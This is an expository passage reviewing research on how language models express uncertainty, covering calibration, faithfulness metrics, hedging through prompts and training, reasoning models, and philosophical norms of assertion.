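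Ellinger and Groh wanted models to do this directly, without comparing several responses every time. They asked each model 20 times when and where famous people were born and died, and looked for the most specific answer that at least 16 responses agreed on. This agreement measures the model's intrinsic confidence, meaning the confidence shown by its behavior. If the responses gave different days in 1879, for example, they trained the model to answer "1879". If too few responses agreed even on a coarse answer, they trained it to say "I don't know". For other questions, such as who wrote a book, they tested whether the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than 20 wrong ones.

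They trained four models with 1.2 to 31 billion parameters. Accuracy on dates rose by 9.12 to 42.13 percentage points, and the score that counts informativeness rose by 17.52 to 77.01 points on a scale where a correct exact date earns 100. A model can become more accurate just by giving vaguer answers, so the gain in accuracy alone would prove little. The gain in the second score shows that the models gained more by avoiding errors than they lost in detail.

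Ellinger and Groh compared their training with a simpler remedy, a fixed limit on specificity that ignores the model's confidence, such as shortening every date to the year. They used the best such limit, chosen after seeing the test results. The three smaller models still did better with training on at least some of the questions about dates and places, but Ellinger and Groh don't claim this for the largest model. On other sets of questions, all four models made their answers less specific more often when their original confidence was low, as they should.

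The method relies on agreement rather than truth, so if a model has learned a false birth year and repeats it in all 20 responses, the training will teach it to keep giving that year. A coarser answer also can't show how likely it is to be right, because "1879" looks the same whether 16 or all 20 responses agreed on it. Adding a hedge to a specific date doesn't solve this by itself, because "probably 10 March 1879" leaves the user unsure whether the doubt is about the day, the month or the year.

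## How should a language model express its confidence?

A model that is unsure of a painter's exact birthday can give just the year, "1879", and can add its confidence in the year, as in "probably 1879" or "I'm 80% sure it was 1879". You can check this wording against the facts. The model is calibrated if, for example, about 80 of every 100 answers it labels "80% sure" are true. You can also check the wording against the model's intrinsic confidence, usually measured by the agreement among repeated samples. If 16 of 20 samples give 1879, "80% sure" matches the model's intrinsic confidence, even if the painter was born in 1881. Researchers call this match faithfulness.

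### Calibration without faithfulness, and the reverse

Suppose a model says it is 60% sure of each of 100 answers, and 60 of them are true, so it is perfectly calibrated. When asked each question repeatedly, however, it gives the same answer 90% of the time for half of the questions and only 30% of the time for the other half. Its stated confidence is therefore 30 points below its rate of agreement on the first half and 30 points above it on the second. If its rate of agreement matches its accuracy, it is right on 45 of the first 50 questions and 15 of the other 50. A user who relies only on answers that are at least 75% likely to be true would ignore all 100, because she can't tell from the stated confidence which 50 she could have used.

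A model can also be faithful without being calibrated. If its training text contained a false birth year, it may output that year in all 20 samples and word the answer as certain. The wording matches the model's intrinsic confidence exactly, but if such errors are common, many of the answers worded as certain will be false.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) also uses a constant confidence of 60% to show that calibration does not require discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Published results for factual questions mostly lie between 70% and 85%.

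With discrimination that low, a model can't avoid errors by declining to answer unless it also withholds many right answers. Yona and her co-authors simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions and had a discrimination of 71%. To reduce its wrong answers to 5% of questions, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With a discrimination of 85%, it would still have to withhold about 28%, and that share falls below 5% only when discrimination reaches about 95%. The small model that Wu and colleagues trained reached 90%, but on math problems, where a model can check its work more easily than it can check an obscure fact.

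Yona and colleagues therefore propose that a model should hedge its uncertain answers. If it has 100 answers that are each 60% likely to be true, declining to give any of them avoids about 40 errors but also withholds about 60 true answers. They redefine a hallucination as a confident error, so a suitably hedged false answer counts only as a mistaken hypothesis. They compare such a model to a doctor whose patients trust her because she distinguishes a diagnosis from a suspicion, even though she doesn't know everything.

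Under the new definition, a developer could train a model to add "I think" to every answer, and its false answers would no longer count as hallucinations, though its users would be no better informed. For this reason, Yona and her co-authors require the hedge to reflect the model's confidence in each particular answer. They also argue that faithfulness is more achievable than accuracy, because it only requires the model to match something researchers can compute from the model itself, rather than the world.

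### How to measure faithfulness

The usual measure comes from a 2024 paper by Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva. Researchers first use a language model to split a response into separate claims. For example, "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" contains one claim about his job and one about his birth year. They then sample the original model again, often 20 times, and count how many of the new responses contradict each claim:

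intrinsic confidence = 1 − (responses that contradict the claim ÷ responses sampled)

Next they rate the claim's decisiveness, which is how likely a reader would think it is to be true, judging only by the wording. In practice, another language model usually provides this rating. The score for the response is

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|.

Suppose none of the samples contradicts the claim that Obama is a politician, and the response words it with complete certainty. Intrinsic and expressed confidence are then both 1, so the gap between them is 0. If 2 of 20 samples give a birth year other than 1961, intrinsic confidence in 1961 is 0.9. If the response says "possibly" and that word conveys a confidence of 0.5, the gap is 0.4. The average gap is 0.2, so the response scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

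Suppose a model is asked where Latif will go and names the four schools in the same proportions as earlier applicants chose them. The table shows how some possible answers would score if "I think" conveys a probability of 0.6.

| Answer | Intrinsic confidence | Decisiveness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He's going to Yale." | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| "I think he's going to Yale." | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
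| "There's a 38% chance he'll go to Yale." | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| "He's going to Yale or Harvard." | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| "He's going to one of the four." | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last answer gets a perfect score although the user learns nothing from it. Like Locke's advice on assent, the measure does not reward informativeness. When a model declines to answer, it makes no claim, so researchers leave that response out of the average. Training a model only to be faithful could therefore produce one that gives users very little information, and the developer would need a separate reward for specific answers, such as the one Ellinger and Groh use for dates.

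### What does a score of 0.5 mean?

A model that is seldom unsure can get a high average score by always sounding certain. To prevent this, researchers sort the responses into ten bands by intrinsic confidence, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1. They average the scores within each band, then average those results, giving each band equal weight.

If a model always sounds certain, its decisiveness is 1, so its score at intrinsic confidence c is 1 − (1 − c), or c. Averaged over all values of c from 0 to 1, the score is 0.5. Yona and her co-authors interpret 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. They report that current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and conclude that these models' wording is weakly related to their confidence.

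The formula doesn't quite support that conclusion, because a model can score well above 0.5 when its wording and its confidence are unrelated. If its decisiveness is always d, the average gap is

∫₀¹ |d − c| dc = (d² + (1 − d)²)/2.

This is 1/2 when d is 1 and 1/4 when d is 1/2. A model that added "possibly" to every answer, with a decisiveness of 0.5, would score 0.75. One that chose its decisiveness at random between 0 and 1 would score about 0.67. So a score of 0.7 does not show that the hedges carry information about particular answers, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could happen just because the model hedges more. To find out, researchers also need to check whether decisiveness rises with confidence.

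### Asking models to hedge

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on ten sets of questions. When the models weren't told to express uncertainty, their average scores were between 0.36 and 0.54. The models often didn't hedge, even when their repeated answers were inconsistent. Scores can fall below 0.5 when some confidence bands contain no responses. For example, a model that always sounds certain will score about 0.3 if its intrinsic confidence is always about 0.3.

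Simple instructions to express uncertainty raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62, even when the researchers chose the best instruction for each model and set of questions. The exact wording of the instruction mattered little. The correlation between a model's average decisiveness and its average confidence across the tests was statistically significant for only two of the 16 models.

A longer prompt did better. It described the model as keenly aware of its own confidence and gave examples of hedges. On PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and works, it raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75. Liu and colleagues consider the description of self-awareness crucial, but when they removed it and kept the examples, the score was still 0.69, so the examples accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. Putting "possibly" in every answer would also score 0.75, so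 the prompt may have made the model hedge more in general without making it much better at hedging in the right places.

### Training models to hedge

Training can make a larger difference. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, sampled ten answers from a model for each of 5,654 PopQA questions. They estimated the model's confidence in each answer from how many of the others contradicted it, and added a matching hedge from a fixed list, such as "likely" for a confidence between 0.55 and 0.70. Then they trained the model on the hedged answers. The method doesn't require anyone to know which answers are correct. The table shows the scores on other PopQA questions.

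| Version | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original model, asked to express uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Trained, with the hedge after the answer | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Trained, with the hedge inside the answer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

With hedges inside its answers, the 13-billion-parameter model also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of questions. These scores are only a little above 0.75, but the trained model used the whole list of hedges, from "impossible" to "certain", rather than repeating one medium hedge. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points across the tests.

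The list itself is a problem. When Eikema and colleagues asked who directed *Two of Us*, the trained model's answer was that it was "unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". More than half of its PopQA answers described something as impossible or almost impossible. Someone who asks for a name and gets a denial will probably wonder why the model mentioned that person at all. In Latif's case, the list would produce "It is somewhat doubtful that Latif will go to Yale", which hides that Yale is his most likely choice. "My best guess is Yale, but I'm only 38% sure" is just as faithful and much more useful. With the list, his 12% chance of going to NYU would also be described as "almost impossible", and his aunt would wrongly rent out her spare room if she believed that.

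Numbers avoid some of these difficulties. Eikema and colleagues trained another version of the model to predict its confidence as a number, and it scored 0.81 on PopQA, compared with 0.78 for words. They suggest that numbers may score higher because, unlike words, they don't have to be converted back into probabilities before scoring. A number also lets each user apply her own threshold, as the landlord does with 0.40.

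Training of this kind can go out of date, because the right hedge depends on the model's current confidence, which further training may change. Yona and colleagues warn that a fixed set of examples can therefore teach a model to hedge on facts it has since learned. They also worry that a model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure. A model using this shortcut would do well on most tests, because models usually are less confident about obscure people. A better test would change the model's confidence while keeping the question the same, as Kumaran and colleagues did when they altered Gemma's internal activity to see whether it would abstain.

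### Does "probably" always mean the same thing?

The scores so far depend on how people interpret hedges. If a model consistently says "perhaps" when it is quite confident, its users could learn what it means, as you can with a colleague who always says "probably" when she knows.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's intrinsic confidence over all the sentences that contained it, then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence when it used the hedge again.

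For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same set and by 0.26 on questions from other sets. So a user who learned what its "probably" means in one subject could be badly wrong about what it means in another. For many models, a given hedge went with higher confidence on easier sets of questions, so users would also need to know how hard the question was. Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller errors, 0.08 and 0.12, but all of its hedges went with nearly the same confidence, which makes small errors easy to achieve.

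The hedges were also hard to tell apart in the other models. Within a set of questions, the standard deviation of the hedges' average confidences was at most 29% of their mean, and for GPT-5 it was 16%. Most models' expressions kept a fairly stable ranking across subjects, but this was largely because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the expressions. When they left it out, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the open model Qwen3-32B. You can learn something from whether these models hedge at all, but much less from whether they use "likely" or "possibly".

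Prompts that describe the model as self-aware made the hedges even harder to tell apart. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% to 13% of the mean. This fits the suspicion that such prompts raise faithfulness scores partly by making models hedge more everywhere.

### Hesitation in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer. Users may take these steps as a sign of careful thought, and doubt expressed in them would be useful if it reflected real uncertainty. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared two small models with versions that other researchers had trained further on examples of long reasoning. The table shows their results on graduate-level questions, with confidence estimated from the models' internal activity.

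| Model | Decisiveness | Intrinsic confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after reasoning training | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B after reasoning training | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

These faithfulness scores cover only the confidence levels that each model reached, so you can't compare them with the earlier range of 0.5 to 0.7. They do show that the trained models sounded far more hesitant without becoming less confident. Prompts that had made ordinary models more faithful had almost no effect on reasoning models.

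This hesitation may not be a fault. Someone checking a proof may write "Is this right?" beside a step she is fairly sure of, because questioning each step helps her catch mistakes. She isn't telling anyone that she doubts it. If developers show the steps to users, though, the users may think the model is unsure when it isn't. Yona and her co-authors cite other studies in which reasoning models were better at expressing their confidence. The findings may be compatible, since a model can hesitate at many steps and still accurately describe its confidence in the final answer.

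Intrinsic confidence may not be a single quantity. Gani and colleagues estimated it in three ways for the same pieces of reasoning. Decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with an estimate based on the probabilities of the model's words, but at only 0.10 with one based on agreement among repeated samples. This weakens the argument that faithfulness is achievable because the target lies inside the model. Researchers can compute each estimate, but they still have to decide which one the wording should match.

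### Wording that matches the truth

A developer can try to make a model's wording match how often it is right, rather than match its intrinsic confidence. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, do this by rewriting answers after a model has produced them. They estimate the model's confidence in an answer, for example from agreement among 20 samples. They use questions with known answers to measure how often the model is right at each level of confidence, and correct the estimate accordingly. They then look up hedges that readers associate with the corrected number, and another model rewrites the answer to include one.

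This method reduced the mismatch between wording and accuracy by 45% to 59%, depending on the set of questions, when it started from agreement among samples. When the researchers learned the correction from exam questions and applied it to reading comprehension, or the other way round, the reduction was about 30%. Rewriting also worked better than asking the model to hedge. However, three language models judged the wording in place of human readers, although the researchers had checked the models' judgments against human ratings.

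Yeh and colleagues also say their method improves faithfulness, but they use the word in a different sense. For them, wording is faithful if readers are not surprised when they learn the truth. They represent readers' interpretations of an answer by a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Its mean, α/(α + β), is the average probability that readers give the answer, and α + β is larger when readers agree more. Once the truth is known, the researchers add 1 to α if the answer was right or 1 to β if it was wrong. They measure surprise as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions, multiplied by α + β.

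In one test, wrong answers had an average surprise of 2.93 when readers agreed that the answers sounded confident, and 0.49 when the answers sounded confident to some readers and doubtful to others. The measure therefore penalizes a wrong answer less if its wording is ambiguous. That may be reasonable for the audience as a whole, since fewer people were misled, but it doesn't help those who were, and it could reward a model for being vague.

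The two standards can require different words for the same answer. Suppose a model gives the same birth year in 19 of 20 samples, but similar answers have been right only 60% of the time. The model should say "almost certainly" to be faithful, in Yona's sense, but "probably" to be calibrated. Liu and colleagues found signs of this conflict. They asked GPT-4o mini to recall relevant facts and reflect on them before stating its confidence, a technique meant to improve calibration. Its faithfulness on PopQA fell from 0.57 to 0.21.

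"Probably" is more useful to a user who wants to know when the painter was born, because she cares how likely the year is to be right. The model's tendency to repeat an answer matters to her only as evidence of that. But calibration alone would also permit "60% sure" for every answer. Yeh and colleagues' correction avoids this by assigning more confidence to answers with higher agreement, as long as agreement goes with accuracy. The correction seems better when a developer can test the model on enough similar questions. Otherwise, agreement among samples may be the best evidence the developer has, and faithful wording at least conveys that evidence to the user.

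### What users do with a hedge

Liu and colleagues report earlier research in which expressions of uncertainty made people more cautious and helped them complete tasks more accurately with an AI system. In their own study, human judges preferred answers written with the longer prompt to answers written with a simple instruction to hedge in 83% of comparisons. This is evidence about which answers people like, but it doesn't measure whether the hedges improve decisions. To measure that, researchers would have to let people act on the answers, as the landlord does, and count how often they rely on false ones or ignore true ones.

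People may also prefer a model that sounds confident, and constant hedging can look like incompetence. Yona and her co-authors reply that a model can express doubt about a particular date or line of code and state the rest plainly. Saying that the painter "was born in 1879, probably in March" expresses doubt only about the month.

Giving the reason for the doubt also helps. If the model says "It depends which of the two painters you mean", the user knows to clarify her question, and if it says "I don't remember the exact date", she knows to look it up. She couldn't learn which to do from a single number. A model that can search the web can look the date up itself, but it still needs some measure of its own confidence. Otherwise it may search for things it already knows, or replace a correct answer with a website's mistake.

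### Does a language model assert anything?

If a model tells you that the painter was born in 1879, you might treat this as an assertion, or as something more like a thermometer reading, which can be wrong without breaking a rule. The comparison has some appeal because most proposed norms of assertion require belief, and it is disputed whether models believe anything. A model also can't be embarrassed or lose a friend's trust when it gets something wrong.

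People use a model's answers much as they use testimony. They ask questions, believe the answers, pass them on and complain when they turn out to be false. Graham looks for the rule of assertion that people enforce on one another. People can also enforce a rule on a model, since users can abandon it and developers can retrain it. We can therefore ask which rule would be best without first deciding whether the model has beliefs.

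Developers could let a model state without a hedge only what it knows, but they can't easily check this, because philosophers disagree about what knowledge requires even in people. Developers could instead set a threshold they can test, so that the model states an answer without a hedge only if similar answers have been right, say, 99% of the time. That would stop it from asserting obscure birthdays it would probably get wrong. But it would also let the model tell someone that his lottery ticket has lost, as if it had seen the result. So the model would also need a rule against implying that it has evidence it lacks.

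Another option is to require only that the model report its own confidence faithfully. Yona and colleagues say that "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, but a user will take it to mean that the answer is probably true. A faithful model doesn't lie, but it may still be at fault, like Augustine's man who says what he believes. They call a model's confident errors honest mistakes, which only better knowledge can correct. That is too generous if a developer already knows from tests that the model is often wrong when its confidence is high.

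A model could also aim to say whatever is most useful to the person asking. This explains why the landlord should get a number, while a curious friend may prefer "probably Yale". But if usefulness were the only rule, a model could exaggerate its confidence whenever that led someone to a better decision, and users who discovered this could no longer trust the confidence it expressed.

Mandelkern and Dorst's weak norm would let a model state even an improbable best guess without a hedge. That suits listeners who can tell it is a guess, but people who consult a model are usually in the landlord's position. They don't know the answer, and they can't see whether the model has a reliable source or gave a different answer in most of its other samples. An unhedged answer should therefore meet a high, tested standard of accuracy, and a best guess should come with a hedge or a number. If a user asks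 where Latif will go and adds "just guess", she has lowered the standard, and the model can simply answer "Yale".
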